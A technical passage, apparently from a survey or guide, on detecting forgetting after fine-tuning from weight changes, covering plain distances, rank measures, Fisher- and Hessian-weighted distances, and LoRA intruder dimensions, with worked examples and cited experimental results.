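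Much of the path can be noise. If 100 steps of equal length go in random directions in a high-dimensional space, the path is 100 steps long but the displacement is only about 10 steps, the square root of 100. Two of Altaf's runs on Python code came close to this pattern. One took about 680 steps and moved the weights by 6.3, and the other took about 1,820 steps and moved them by 10.1. The longer run took 2.7 times as many steps but moved the weights only 1.6 times as far, which is about the square root of 2.7.

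The content of the training data made less difference. A run on instructions and answers, with about as many steps as the longer code run, moved the weights by 10.4. A run on Wikipedia articles moved them by 12.1, and a run on the same articles with their words shuffled moved them by 12.3. Altaf did not measure what these models forgot, but a detector that relied on distance might mostly measure how long the model was trained.

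### Measuring across several tasks

When a model learns a series of tasks, one can measure how far its weights have moved from the previous checkpoint or from each earlier one. The distance from the previous checkpoint shows how far the latest task moved the weights. Forgetting of the first task depends on all the movement since then, and adding up the distances for the separate tasks doesn't give the total displacement. If two tasks move the weights by 3 and then by 4, the weights end up 7 from where they started if both moves go in the same direction, 5 if the moves are at right angles, and 1 if they are opposite.

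The reference checkpoint for each old task is the one saved just after the model learned it when predicting backward transfer, and the one that performed best on it when predicting the forgetting score. Storing a full copy of the model for every task can take a lot of space. When the aim is to protect the abilities of one pretrained model, it is enough to keep the original and measure every change from it. If each update were measured from the previous checkpoint instead, every update could look harmless while the model drifted far from the original.

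### Distances as evidence of retention

Some papers present a small distance between weights as evidence that their method prevents forgetting. Marouf, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Ensemble Models Are Strong Continual Learners*, proposed CoFiMA, which averages a network's weights from before and after each task and gives more influence to the weights that matter more for each task. On CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, they report a distance between consecutive tasks of 2.00 for CoFiMA and 3.17 for SLCA, the method they built on. Final accuracy was 92.8% for CoFiMA and 91.5% for SLCA. On photographs of birds, the distances were 1.67 and 2.86, and the accuracies were 87.1% and 84.7%.

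Averaging shortens the distance whether or not it prevents any forgetting. In the simpler version of the method, which treats all weights equally, the new weights are

λ × (trained weights) + (1 − λ) × (old weights),

so the distance from the old weights is exactly λ times what it would have been without averaging. Marouf and colleagues used λ = 0.4 in this experiment, which removes 60% of the movement. At λ = 0 the distance would be zero and the network would learn nothing. They also report accuracy over all tasks, with no separate forgetting score, so some of the improvement may come from learning the new tasks better.

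Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RAFT*, offer similar evidence for a language model. Their method rewrites the training answers in the model's own style and penalises outputs that differ from the original model's. On SmolLM3-3B, the average relative L2 distance was 0.0458, against 0.0524 for standard fine-tuning. Retention was better too:

| | Original model | Standard fine-tuning | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
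| MS-Bench (answering questions) | 68.0 | 61.5 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions about format) | 31.2 | 24.9 | 31.4 |

Performance on IFEval recovered completely with a weight distance only 13% shorter. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Li and colleagues found only minor changes with any method. The same difference in distance would therefore have been a useful sign of forgetting on IFEval but a false alarm on MMLU. Li and colleagues acknowledge that weight distance isn't the only factor in forgetting.

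None of these comparisons validates a detector, because each compares two methods, and a measure unrelated to forgetting would rank two models correctly half the time. The methods also differ in ways that could reduce both distance and forgetting without one causing the other. Validation requires many runs, preferably of one method with varied data and settings.

There is also evidence that a larger weight change does not always mean more forgetting. In *Overcoming Long-term Catastrophic Forgetting through Adversarial Neural Pruning and Synaptic Consolidation*, Peng, Tang and colleagues (2019) introduced ANPyC, a method that protects the parameters an old task needs and frees the others to change. On ten permuted MNIST tasks, its backward transfer was −3.4 percentage points, compared with −18.8 for plain training and −6.5 for plain training with a separate output layer for each task. In a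 similar experiment with six tasks, ANPyC's parameters changed more between the first task and the last than those of either baseline, yet its average accuracy was higher. Permuted MNIST is an artificial benchmark, but the result agrees with what Kim and colleagues found in their materials model.

Plain distance would be an excellent guide to forgetting if every direction in parameter space mattered equally. In *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*, He, Bai and Yang (2026) analyse a linear model with random inputs, where every direction does matter equally. In that model, forgetting equals the increase in squared distance from the old task's true parameters. Distance from the reference checkpoint can still mislead even there, because the checkpoint may contain errors that later training happens to correct. With real inputs, some directions matter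 far more than others, which is why each parameter is weighted by its sensitivity.

### How many directions the update uses

Two updates of the same size can have very different shapes, since one may make a few strong changes and the other thousands of weak ones. Researchers summarise the singular values of ΔW with several measures of rank. The largest singular value is written σ₁, and the squared singular values are often called the energy.

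The first numerical column below is for an invented 100 by 100 matrix with one singular value equal to 10 and the other 99 equal to 1. The last two columns show averages from Altaf for Qwen2.5-0.5B, as a share of the maximum possible rank.

| Measure | Definition | Invented matrix | Instruction fine-tuning | Random matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Number of singular values of at least 0.01σ₁ | 100 | 0.973 | 0.996 |
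| Effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσ | 88 | 0.816 | 0.928 |
| Energy rank | Fewest directions that hold 90% of the energy | 81 | 0.541 | 0.716 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 2 | 0.097 | 0.436 |

The invented matrix uses all 100 directions or about two, depending on the measure. Both descriptions are fair because it has one strong direction and many weak ones. The fine-tuning update has a similar shape. Its threshold count is 97% of the maximum, so Altaf first thought the update was almost like noise, but its stable rank is 78% below that of random matrices of the same shapes.

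Every measure needs such a baseline because random matrices don't have equal singular values either. For an m by n matrix of random numbers, the stable rank is close to

mn / (√m + √n)².

The stable rank of pure noise is about a quarter of the maximum for a square matrix and 53% of the maximum for a 128 by 896 matrix. One group of attention matrices in the fine-tuned Qwen model had that second shape, and their updates had an average stable rank of 25.1% of the maximum. This would look like pure noise in a square matrix, but it is less than half the noise value for a 128 by 896 matrix. The threshold count also depends on an arbitrary cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 1% to 10% of σ₁ widens the gap between the update and noise from 2% to 18%.

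Matrices other than fine-tuning updates also have stable ranks far from that of noise, though. The pretrained weights had a stable rank of 0.178. The difference between the two unrelated OLMo models had one of 0.077, almost the same as the real fine-tuning update's 0.080, so rank measures would not have revealed the mistake about the parent.

### What the shape leaves out

To test whether training a model to follow instructions or human preferences leaves a recognisable shape in the weights, Altaf trained models on different data with the same settings and number of tokens. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the stable rank was nearly the same for instructions (0.097), Wikipedia (0.093) and code (0.094). The three differed clearly in SmolLM2-360M, but instructions fell between the other two. Shuffled Wikipedia text, from which a model can learn little beyond word frequencies, gave the most concentrated update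 in both models.

Altaf also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers. In a control run, the preferred and rejected answers were swapped in a random half of the pairs, leaving no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the model trained on the real data chose the preferred answer 65% of the time, and the control model 51%, about the same as guessing. Yet both updates had an L2 norm of 1.37, and their stable ranks were 0.053 and 0.055, so neither the size nor the shape of the update showed whether the model had learned the preferences.

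The most direct test of size and shape used Qwen3-0.6B and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model solved 59.5% of the problems, and the official instruction-tuned version solved 64.5%. Altaf then replaced the real update to each matrix with random noise of the same L2 norm, and accuracy fell to between 4% and 5%. Another replacement kept all the singular values of the real update but gave them random directions, so its size and every rank measure in the table stayed the same. That model solved 5.8%. This is one test on one small model, but it clearly shows that updates of the same size and shape can leave a model either working or ruined.

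The effective rank of the full weight matrices, as opposed to the update, was also a poor indicator of forgetting. The real update changed it by 0.13%, and the noise changed it by only 0.5% despite destroying the model's ability to do mathematics. This weakens an earlier paper's argument that such a small change is evidence that training after pretraining is superficial.

### Which modules change most

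The layers that change most differ between models and tasks. In the small networks that Peng and colleagues trained on permuted MNIST, the earlier layers changed more than the later ones, perhaps because new arrangements of pixels mainly require new processing near the input. Turkoglu and colleagues found that the main directions of the weight matrices changed most in the early and middle layers of models for satellite imagery. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning the language model BERT mainly changed its top layers.

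In Turkoglu and colleagues' experiments, attention and MLP matrices changed by similar relative amounts. The changes were about 46% for attention and 49% for MLP matrices in satellite models on three benchmarks, and 5% for both in photograph models. The MLP updates had a higher effective rank than the attention updates in all 38 combinations of model and dataset.

The stage of training can matter more than the type of matrix. In OLMo 2 1B, instruction tuning changed the weights by 9.8%, while the later preference and reinforcement learning stages changed them by 0.4% and 0.3%. Someone who started measuring after instruction tuning would see almost no change.

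### A checklist

1. Save the reference checkpoint just before the new training. For a downloaded model, check the supposed parent with a cosine.
2. Count the weights that did not change at all. If there are many, find out whether bf16 rounding cancelled the updates during training.
3. Merge any LoRA update, including its scaling factor. Leave out new output weights, and list embeddings, old output weights and normalisation layers separately.
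4. Do the subtraction in 32-bit arithmetic. Record L1, L2, relative weight change and cosine for each matrix and overall.
5. For a series of tasks, measure from the checkpoint that matches each old task's score.
6. Next to each distance, record the number of steps, the learning rate and the performance on the new task.
7. Compare every rank measure with its value for a random matrix of the same shape.
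8. Before attributing a pattern to a particular kind of training, repeat the run with unrelated data and the same settings.

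## Weighting the movement by the old task's sensitivity

A sensitivity-weighted distance counts each parameter's change in proportion to that parameter's effect on the old task. The usual measure is the curvature of the old task's loss, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move.

### From displacement to damage

Let θ be the parameters at the reference checkpoint, Δ the displacement and L the loss on the old task. A Taylor expansion estimates the loss after the move from the slope and curvature before it:

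L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + g · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ.

Here g is the gradient of the old loss and H is its Hessian, a table with one row and one column for every parameter. The entry H_ij measures how fast the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j moves. The last term multiplies every pair of parameter changes by the matching entry and adds up the results:

ΔᵀHΔ = Σ_i Σ_j H_ij Δ_i Δ_j.

If training on the old task has converged, the gradient is close to zero and the middle term drops out. What remains is the central approximation:

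forgetting ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ.

*Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (Shu, Mu and Dai, 2026) gives the approximation's error as of order ε‖Δ‖ + ‖Δ‖³ when the gradient's norm is at most ε. The approximation is therefore accurate only if the model is well trained and the move is short.

In the toy network introduced earlier, the two parameters have curvatures of 100 and 1, so a move of 0.1 raises the old task's loss by 0.5 along the first and only 0.005 along the second. Moving the second parameter by 0.5, five times as far, raises the loss by 0.125, a quarter as much as moving the first by 0.1.

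The Hessian's eigenvectors are the directions in which its curvatures act separately, and its eigenvalues are those curvatures. No direction is more sharply curved than the one with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, which gives a ceiling:

½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ½ λ_max ‖Δ‖².

Forgetting reaches this ceiling only if the whole move goes along the sharpest direction. For a move in a random direction, each of the p eigenvectors receives on average 1/p of the squared length. The expected damage then depends on the average curvature, which is the trace of H (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by p:

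expected forgetting ≈ ½ ‖Δ‖² tr(H)/p.

In the toy network the average curvature is 50.5, so a random move of 0.1 raises the old task's loss by about 0.25 on average, half the ceiling. The gap can be far wider in a large network. If one parameter out of 1,000 has a curvature of 100 and the rest have 0.01, the average is 0.11 and the ceiling is about 900 times the expected increase.

Fine-tuning doesn't move the parameters in random directions, though. In Altaf's test, random noise of the same norm ruined a model's mathematical ability while the real update did not, so the real update must have mostly avoided the directions that mattered for mathematics. An update can also fall mostly along the directions that matter for the old task, and Shu and colleagues work out when this happens. They compare ordinary gradient descent with zeroth-order training, which estimates the gradient by shifting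 all the parameters slightly in a few random directions and measuring how the new task's loss changes.

Write λ for the old loss's curvature along the new task's gradient, and λ̄ for its average curvature. For steps with the same expected squared length, the damage is proportional to λ under gradient descent and to

(1 − τ)λ + τλ̄, with τ = p/(q + p + 1),

under zeroth-order training with q random directions. With a million parameters and ten directions, τ is almost exactly 1, so the step does about as much damage as a random one. It therefore forgets less than gradient descent only if the new task's gradient happens to point in a direction of above-average curvature. It also learns far less per step. Its average movement along the gradient is only about 0.3% of what gradient descent achieves.

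### A test on digits

Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, tested the roles of curvature and distance on two permuted MNIST tasks. They trained a small network on each task in one of two ways. The "stable" regime used dropout (switching off random units during training), lowered the learning rate between tasks and used batches of 16 images. The "plastic" regime used batches of 256, without dropout or a falling learning rate. The table shows averages over five runs for each combination of regimes, and its last column applies the ceiling formula to those averages.

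| Task 1 | Task 2 | Forgetting of task 1 | λ_max after task 1 | Distance moved | ½ λ_max ‖Δ‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 1.61 | 2.19 | 73.1 | 5,900 |
| Stable | Plastic | 4.77 | 2.21 | 174.4 | 33,600 |
| Plastic | Stable | 12.45 | 7.72 | 74.7 | 21,500 |
| Plastic | Plastic | 19.37 | 7.73 | 178.4 | 123,000 |

The regime for task 1 determined the curvature, and the regime for task 2 determined most of the distance. At either curvature, moving further caused more forgetting. But the network that moved 174.4 from a flat minimum forgot much less than the one that moved 74.7 from a sharp minimum, so a detector based on plain distance would have ranked these two in the wrong order.

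The ceiling also ranks this pair wrongly, since it is higher for the network that forgot less. It is also thousands of times too high to estimate the damage. This is because λ_max describes only the sharpest direction, and the network may hardly have moved along it. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the trace would track forgetting better if the displacement spreads over many directions. However, they found a high correlation between the ceiling and forgetting across a wider set of runs, all with about 90% accuracy on the second task. The ceiling is therefore a fair guide to forgetting only when the differences are large.

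They acknowledge that dropout may also reduce forgetting for reasons unrelated to curvature. Still, the result is direct evidence that moving the parameters the same distance can do much more harm from one checkpoint than from another.

### Fisher information

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. Elastic weight consolidation uses Fisher information instead. For each input x, the model assigns a probability p(y|x) to every possible output y. The Fisher information of parameter i is

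F_i = average of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ_i)²,

where the average runs over the old task's inputs and over outputs drawn from the model's own probabilities. It is large if a small change in the parameter would change those probabilities a lot. The full Fisher matrix also contains, for every pair of parameters, the average product of their two derivatives.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, derive the link to output drift. The KL divergence from the old model to the new one is zero when Δ is zero and can never be negative, so its slope at that point is zero too. Its curvature there is exactly the Fisher matrix F. For small moves, therefore,

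KL(old ‖ new) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ.

A Fisher-weighted distance thus estimates how far the outputs have drifted on the old inputs, without running the new model. If the old model's probabilities match the true ones, the Fisher matrix also equals the Hessian of the usual training loss, and the distance also estimates how much the loss on the old task has risen.

Elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal entries F_i. As *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) notes, this reduces the storage from p² numbers to p. During training, the method adds a penalty of (c/2) Σ F_i Δ_i² to the new loss, where c sets its strength. To use it for monitoring instead, one drops c:

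D = ½ Σ_i F_i Δ_i².

Someone with the old inputs must compute the F_i once, at the reference checkpoint. Anyone can then calculate D from the two checkpoints and the saved F_i, which take up about as much space as the model itself. A company could therefore publish the F_i alongside a model's weights and keep its training data private.

### Five ways to compute the same quantity

Papers on elastic weight consolidation rarely explain how the Fisher information was calculated. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five ways of calculating it, with 30 runs of each, on split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs divided into five tasks of two classes.

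| Version | Which gradients it squares | Final accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Those for every possible answer, weighted by the model's probabilities | 84.9% | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples per task | The same, for 500 random examples | 84.6% | 668 |
| Sampled | That for one answer drawn from the model's probabilities | 83.8% | 817 |
| Empirical | That for the correct answer | 83.3% | 817 |
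| Batched | The sum of the correct-answer gradients in a batch of 128 | 83.4% | 667 |
| No penalty | None | 69.5% | 627 |

The exact calculation on only 500 examples was about as fast as the batched shortcut and more accurate, so van de Ven recommends using fewer examples and keeping the calculation exact when computing time is short. This is hard to do for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would require 100,000 gradients at each position in the text. Sampling one token from the model's probabilities takes much less computation and gives the right value on average. Both the exact and sampled versions work with unlabelled old inputs.

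These accuracies measure how well each version prevents forgetting in an easy setting, where each task has its own output layer. They don't show which version would detect forgetting best. On split MNIST, the best accuracies were almost identical, but the batched version's Fisher values were so much smaller that it worked best with a penalty orders of magnitude stronger than the exact version's. A warning threshold chosen with one version would therefore be meaningless with another. The batched version is probably the most common, since two popular continual-learning libraries use it.

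### Synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses

Synaptic intelligence, which Friedemann Zenke, Ben Poole and Surya Ganguli introduced in 2017, estimates importance while the network is still learning the old task. At every training step, it multiplies each parameter's change by the gradient. With its sign reversed, this product is roughly the amount by which that parameter lowered the loss. Adding up the products over the whole of training (a path integral) gives a total ω_i for each parameter. The importance is

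Ω_i = ω_i / (d_i² + ξ),

where d_i is the parameter's net change during the old task and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the toy network's first parameter starts 0.1 away from its best value. Training lowers the loss by 0.5, and dividing this by 0.1² gives an importance of 50, half the true curvature. Because the importance already includes the factor of ½, the distance to monitor is Σ Ω_i Δ_i².

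In practice, training calculates gradients from small batches of data, so they are noisy. Plain gradient descent moves a parameter by −η times the same noisy gradient that enters the product, so each step adds η times the squared gradient to ω_i. This amount is positive even when the gradient is pure noise, so ω_i overstates how much the parameter helped. A running sum of squared gradients also closely resembles an estimate of Fisher information. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2020) argues that synaptic intelligence relies on the second-order information in the Fisher.

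Memory aware synapses, from Rahaf Aljundi and colleagues in 2018, ignores the loss and measures the effect of each parameter on the size of the network's output f(x):

Ω_i = average of |∂‖f(x)‖² / ∂θ_i|.

The distance is again Σ Ω_i Δ_i². A parameter that affects the output twice as strongly as another counts twice as much in this distance, but four times as much in the Fisher-weighted one, which squares the derivatives. The distance is not in units of loss, so it can rank updates but needs calibration before it can estimate how much the old task's loss will increase.

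| | Elastic weight consolidation | Synaptic intelligence | Memory aware synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data needed | Inputs; also correct answers for the empirical versions | None after the old training ends | Inputs only |
| When to compute it | Once, at the reference checkpoint | At every step of the old training | Once, at the reference checkpoint |
| Cost | One or more gradients per example | A few extra operations per step | About one gradient per example |
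| Distance to monitor | ½ Σ F_i Δ_i² | Σ Ω_i Δ_i² | Σ Ω_i Δ_i² |

Synaptic intelligence takes the least computation if the developer plans for it before training, but someone who downloads a finished model cannot use it because they lack the record of its training. The other two methods work on a downloaded model if suitable inputs are available. For pretrained language models, this usually means using public text in place of the original training data, so the distance reflects sensitivity on that text.

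### Tracing the damage to particular parameters

Each of these distances is a sum with one term per parameter, so adding up the terms within each matrix or layer shows how much of the predicted damage comes from it. If the toy network's first parameter moves by 0.1 and its second by 0.5, the first accounts for only 4% of the squared distance but 80% of the predicted damage. If two layers differed in the same way, ranking them by plain distance would put the wrong one first.

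The ranking identifies parameters whose changes may have caused the forgetting. Confirming this requires restoring those parameters to their reference values and testing the old ability again. If the ability doesn't return, the changes may still have caused the loss, because other parameters may have adapted to them. In the experiment described earlier, correcting the drifted rows of a language model's output matrix recovered very little.

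How far a weight can move before its 4-bit rounded value changes is a poor substitute for sensitivity measured on data. This distance can be computed from the weights alone, and it is often short for small weights, which might be more sensitive. But in Qwen3-1.7B, Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of only −0.175 between this distance and Fisher information over 20 million weights. In individual matrices, the correlation ranged from −0.32 to +0.13.

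### Parameters that act together

The diagonal distances leave out interactions between parameters. Suppose the old loss is 50(x + y)², which has a curvature of 100 in each parameter. From x = y = 0, raising x by 0.1 and lowering y by 0.1 leaves the loss unchanged, while raising both by 0.1 increases it by 2. The diagonal estimate of the increase is 1 in both cases.

Real networks contain many pairs of weights like these, whose product stays the same when one grows and the other shrinks. The diagonal estimate will therefore raise false alarms when changes cancel and miss damage when they reinforce each other. It is hard to tell from results on preventing forgetting how much this matters in practice. In a 20-task comparison by Mirzadeh and colleagues, elastic weight consolidation reduced average forgetting from 0.53 to 0.23 on permuted MNIST but only from 0.52 to 0.48 on rotated MNIST. Poor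 diagonal estimates could explain the second result, but so could a badly chosen penalty or the greater similarity of the rotated tasks.

### Sensitivity changes as the model moves

The saved importance values describe the reference checkpoint, and they go out of date as training continues. For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ and gives the correct answer a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Its Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 when the model is 99% sure and 0.25, about 25 times as much, when it is 50% sure. A confident model therefore looks insensitive to changes in θ until θ has moved far enough to make the model unsure.

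Moving the model's predicted probability from 99% to 50% changes its log-odds, θ, by about 4.6. The quadratic approximation, using the Fisher information at the starting point, gives a KL divergence of 0.10, but the actual value is 0.64. For the move from 50% to 99%, it gives 2.6, while the actual value is 1.6. The approximation can therefore be too low or too high for a large move, even in a model with a single parameter.

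Recomputing the importance values periodically requires the old inputs each time. If the correct answers are also available, measuring the old loss directly is simpler. The main advantage of a saved sensitivity estimate is that it needs the old data only once.

A further error arises if the reference checkpoint isn't at a minimum of the loss. Liu and colleagues moved Qwen3-1.7B in a straight line from its 4-bit version to its original weights. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error that falls as a model improves, fell throughout, from 11.34 to 10.30. A Fisher-weighted distance is never negative, so if measured from the 4-bit version, it would have grown steadily while the model got better.

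### Averaging gradients before squaring them

The batched shortcut biases the estimate because it averages gradients before squaring them. If two examples have gradients of +3 and −3, the average of the squares is 9, but the square of the average is 0. Standard training code returns gradients already combined over a batch or a passage of text, so squaring its output introduces this bias. For n independent gradients with an expected value of zero, the result is too small by a factor of about n.

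Multiplying by n corrects this simple case, but not the general one. If a parameter's gradient has mean m and variance s² across examples, the correct value is m² + s², but squaring the average over a batch of b examples gives m² + s²/b. With a batch of 100, a parameter with m = 1 and s² = 0 gets the same value, 1, as a parameter with m = 0 and s² = 100, although the second is 100 times as important. The bias can change which parameters look important as well as shrinking the total. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* describes a correction that subtracts a suitable fraction of one batch's gradient from another's before squaring, which restores the right proportions.

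*Fishers for Free?* (2025) approximates the Fisher diagonal with the running average of squared gradients that common optimisers already keep, so it needs little extra computation. These gradients are combined across examples before they are squared. With the right rescaling, the approximation may be good enough to rank parameters, but anyone who uses it to set a threshold should first compare it with a Fisher diagonal calculated from individual examples.

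Liu and colleagues measured this error on Qwen3-1.7B. They estimated the model's diagonal Fisher from about 49,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, moved every weight by a random amount within the range allowed by 4-bit rounding, and compared the predicted rise in loss with the real one. The real rise was 196 times the predicted one when weights moved by up to a quarter of that range, and 383 times when they could move through all of it. They also report a factor of 16 for the smallest moves, but the two repeats disagreed about whether the loss had risen.

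The omitted interactions between parameters cannot explain this, because they cancel on average when every weight moves independently. That leaves two possible explanations, which the experiment did not separate. The moves may have been too large for the quadratic approximation. The code also squared gradients averaged over 1,024 tokens, which could make the Fisher too small by a factor of up to about 1,000.

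The averaging bias could explain most of the error at the shorter distance, but it would be the same at every distance, so it can't explain why the error doubled at the longer one. The quadratic approximation was probably failing too. Damage grew faster than the square of the distance on Qwen3-1.7B, with an exponent of about 2.4, but more slowly on Qwen3-4B, with an exponent between 1.7 and 1.9. The direction of the approximation's error therefore can't be predicted from one model to the next.

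### The quadratic on real fine-tuning runs

Random changes are a poor substitute for fine-tuning, so the most relevant test uses real updates. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, using OLMo language models with 60 million parameters. They pretrained the models on 12 to 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on computer code at a range of learning rates. For each run, they compared the real loss on pretraining text with the prediction from ½ ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ was that run's displacement. They used the full Hessian H rather than the diagonal approximation, which is feasible because software can calculate HΔ without storing H.

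The prediction was usually too high, which makes it a rough upper bound on forgetting. It was close to the real loss at low fine-tuning learning rates, but the gap grew with higher rates and with longer pretraining. The gap was smallest for models pretrained with high learning rates. Used as a warning signal, such an estimate would tend to raise false alarms but seldom miss serious damage. However, this pattern was observed in small models and is not guaranteed to hold elsewhere.

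This is the opposite of the error that Liu and colleagues found. The two experiments used different models and different kinds of parameter movement, but the contrast gives some reason to attribute much of the shortfall in theirs to the Fisher estimate. It also means that the full Hessian's success doesn't extend to the diagonal distances, which take less compute and which people can calculate without the old data. Calculating HΔ requires pretraining text, and anyone who has that text can measure the loss on it directly.

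Watts and colleagues also compared models pretrained with a standard optimiser and with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours flat minima by calculating each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. After the models were fine-tuned on code to the same performance, the pretraining loss had risen by about 0.5 for the standard model and 0.1 for the SAM model. The researchers traced the difference to the SAM model's lower curvature along the fine-tuning direction, not to smaller parameter changes. In a larger, billion-parameter model, a late phase of SAM training reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics but did not help with a music dataset.

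A limit on plain weight distance would therefore have to differ between base models, even those with the same architecture and nearly the same pretraining loss. It would also have to be lower for later checkpoints, because curvature along the fine-tuning direction rose with the number of pretraining tokens. A distance that was safe for an early checkpoint may cause serious forgetting in a later one.

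## Finding new dominant directions in the updated weights

Sensitivity-weighted distances require old data or text that can stand in for it. Another kind of check needs only the original and updated weights, and involves finding strong directions in the updated matrix that were not in the original. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024, later presented at NeurIPS 2025), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues found such directions in models fine-tuned with LoRA and named them intruder dimensions.

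### How to find an intruder

An intruder dimension is a leading singular vector of the updated matrix that is nearly at right angles to every singular vector of the original. The procedure for one weight matrix is short:

1. Calculate the singular values and singular vectors of the original matrix and of the updated one.
2. Take the ten output directions of the updated matrix with the largest singular values.
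3. Compute each one's cosine with every output direction of the original matrix, and keep the largest. Ignore minus signs, as *Beyond LoRA* (2026) does, because a singular vector and its negative describe the same direction.
4. Count the new direction as an intruder if its largest cosine is below a cutoff, such as 0.5.

Adding up the counts for all the matrices gives a total for the model.

A direction can be nearly perpendicular to every old one, even though the old directions together span the whole space. The squares of its cosines with them must add up to 1, but in a space of 4,096 dimensions all the cosines can be as small as 1/√4,096, or 0.016. In two dimensions the largest can't fall below 0.71, so even a toy example needs a fairly large matrix.

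A 100 by 100 diagonal matrix with singular values evenly spaced from 1 to 2 has the coordinate axes as its singular vectors. Let v be the unit vector whose entries are all 0.1. The table shows the leading singular vector after adding a rank-one matrix of strength θ along v.

| Update | Largest new singular value | Largest cosine with an old direction | Intruder at a cutoff of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
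| θ = 0.2 along v | 2.01 | 0.76 | No |
| θ = 0.5 along v | 2.16 | 0.27 | Yes |
| θ = 10 along v | 11.5 | 0.11 | Yes |
| θ = 10 along the old top direction | 12 | 1.00 | No |

The weakest update only tilts the old top direction, while the stronger ones along v replace it. An update along the old top direction never creates an intruder, even when it makes that direction six times as strong. Such a change could do a lot of damage without raising the intruder count.

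### Intruders and forgetting

Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, an older language model often used for classifying text, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used LoRA at rank 8 with several learning rates, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on a sample of the model's pretraining text. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.971, compared with 0.59 for LLaMA2-7B models fine-tuned on mathematics or code. The number of intruders had no clear relationship with accuracy on the new task.

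The reported p-values imply only about 15 checkpoints for RoBERTa and 30 for LLaMA2-7B, many of them from the same training runs. Intruders and forgetting both increase with longer training and higher learning rates, so a plain weight distance might have correlated well with forgetting too.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers took the strongest intruder in each matrix and multiplied its singular value by a factor λ, leaving the rest of the matrix alone. At λ = 1 nothing changes, and at λ = 0 the intruder is gone. These are some of the results:

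| Model and new task | LoRA rank | λ | Change in new-task accuracy | Forgetting removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.1 | −3.3% | 52.0% |
| RoBERTa, sentence inference | 1 | 0.1 | −18.7% | 13.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | 33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | 46.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 64 | 0.3 | −5.0% | 12.7% |

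Weakening an intruder slightly often reduced forgetting while barely reducing performance on the new task. As a control, the researchers weakened an original singular vector of similar strength in the RoBERTa models, and forgetting increased. These results are much better evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting than the correlation is. However, more than half of the forgetting remained in most of the published settings, so the figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that LoRA's forgetting is "vastly localized" to intruders. Some of the remaining forgetting may have come from weaker intruders in the same matrices, which the researchers left in place.

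Intruders also build up over a sequence of tasks. The same researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row and merged the LoRA update into the weights after each one. Every task added its own intruders, and the models with the lowest LoRA ranks, which had the most intruders, lost the most accuracy on earlier tasks. Before each test, they retrained the classifier at the end of the network, so the drops in accuracy reflect damage to the layers before it.

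The number of intruders depends heavily on the training settings. LoRA multiplies its update by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a constant the developer chooses. With α = 2r, RoBERTa models had many intruders at ranks up to 16 and few or none at rank 64. With α fixed at 8, even high-rank models had many intruders, and they forgot more despite similar accuracy on the new task.

The intruders' strength is also worth recording, because *VeFA* (2025) reports that some layers have only a moderate number of intruders but a large share of the update outside the original matrix's directions. Neither the number nor the share identifies the affected ability, which could be arithmetic, refusing harmful requests, or anything else.

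### When an intruder appears

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a rule for how strong an update must be to create an intruder. An intruder appears when the update's strongest component exceeds a critical level θ̄, which one can calculate from the singular values of the original matrix alone. If BA is the product of the two thin LoRA matrices, γ is their scaling factor and σ₁ is the largest singular value, the rule is

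s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA)).

Here s* is the factor by which one would have to scale the trained update for an intruder to appear. If s* is 3, the update could be almost three times as strong without producing one. If s* is below 1, the layer should already have an intruder.

The calculation of θ̄ assumes that the update's strongest component points in a random direction relative to the old singular vectors. Random matrix theory then gives the strength at which a new singular value rises above the old ones. This can happen when the update is much weaker than the largest old singular value. In the toy matrix, a strength of 0.5 was enough, although the largest old value was 2.

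Xie and Alanwar tested the rule on 18 LoRA updates, or adapters, for seven base models. In each of 9,840 layer scans, they multiplied the update by 25 different strengths and recorded the first one that produced an intruder. The rule predicted this threshold to within a factor of two for 82% of layers. Assigning every layer its adapter's median measured threshold did about as well, at 83%, although this requires doing the scans first.

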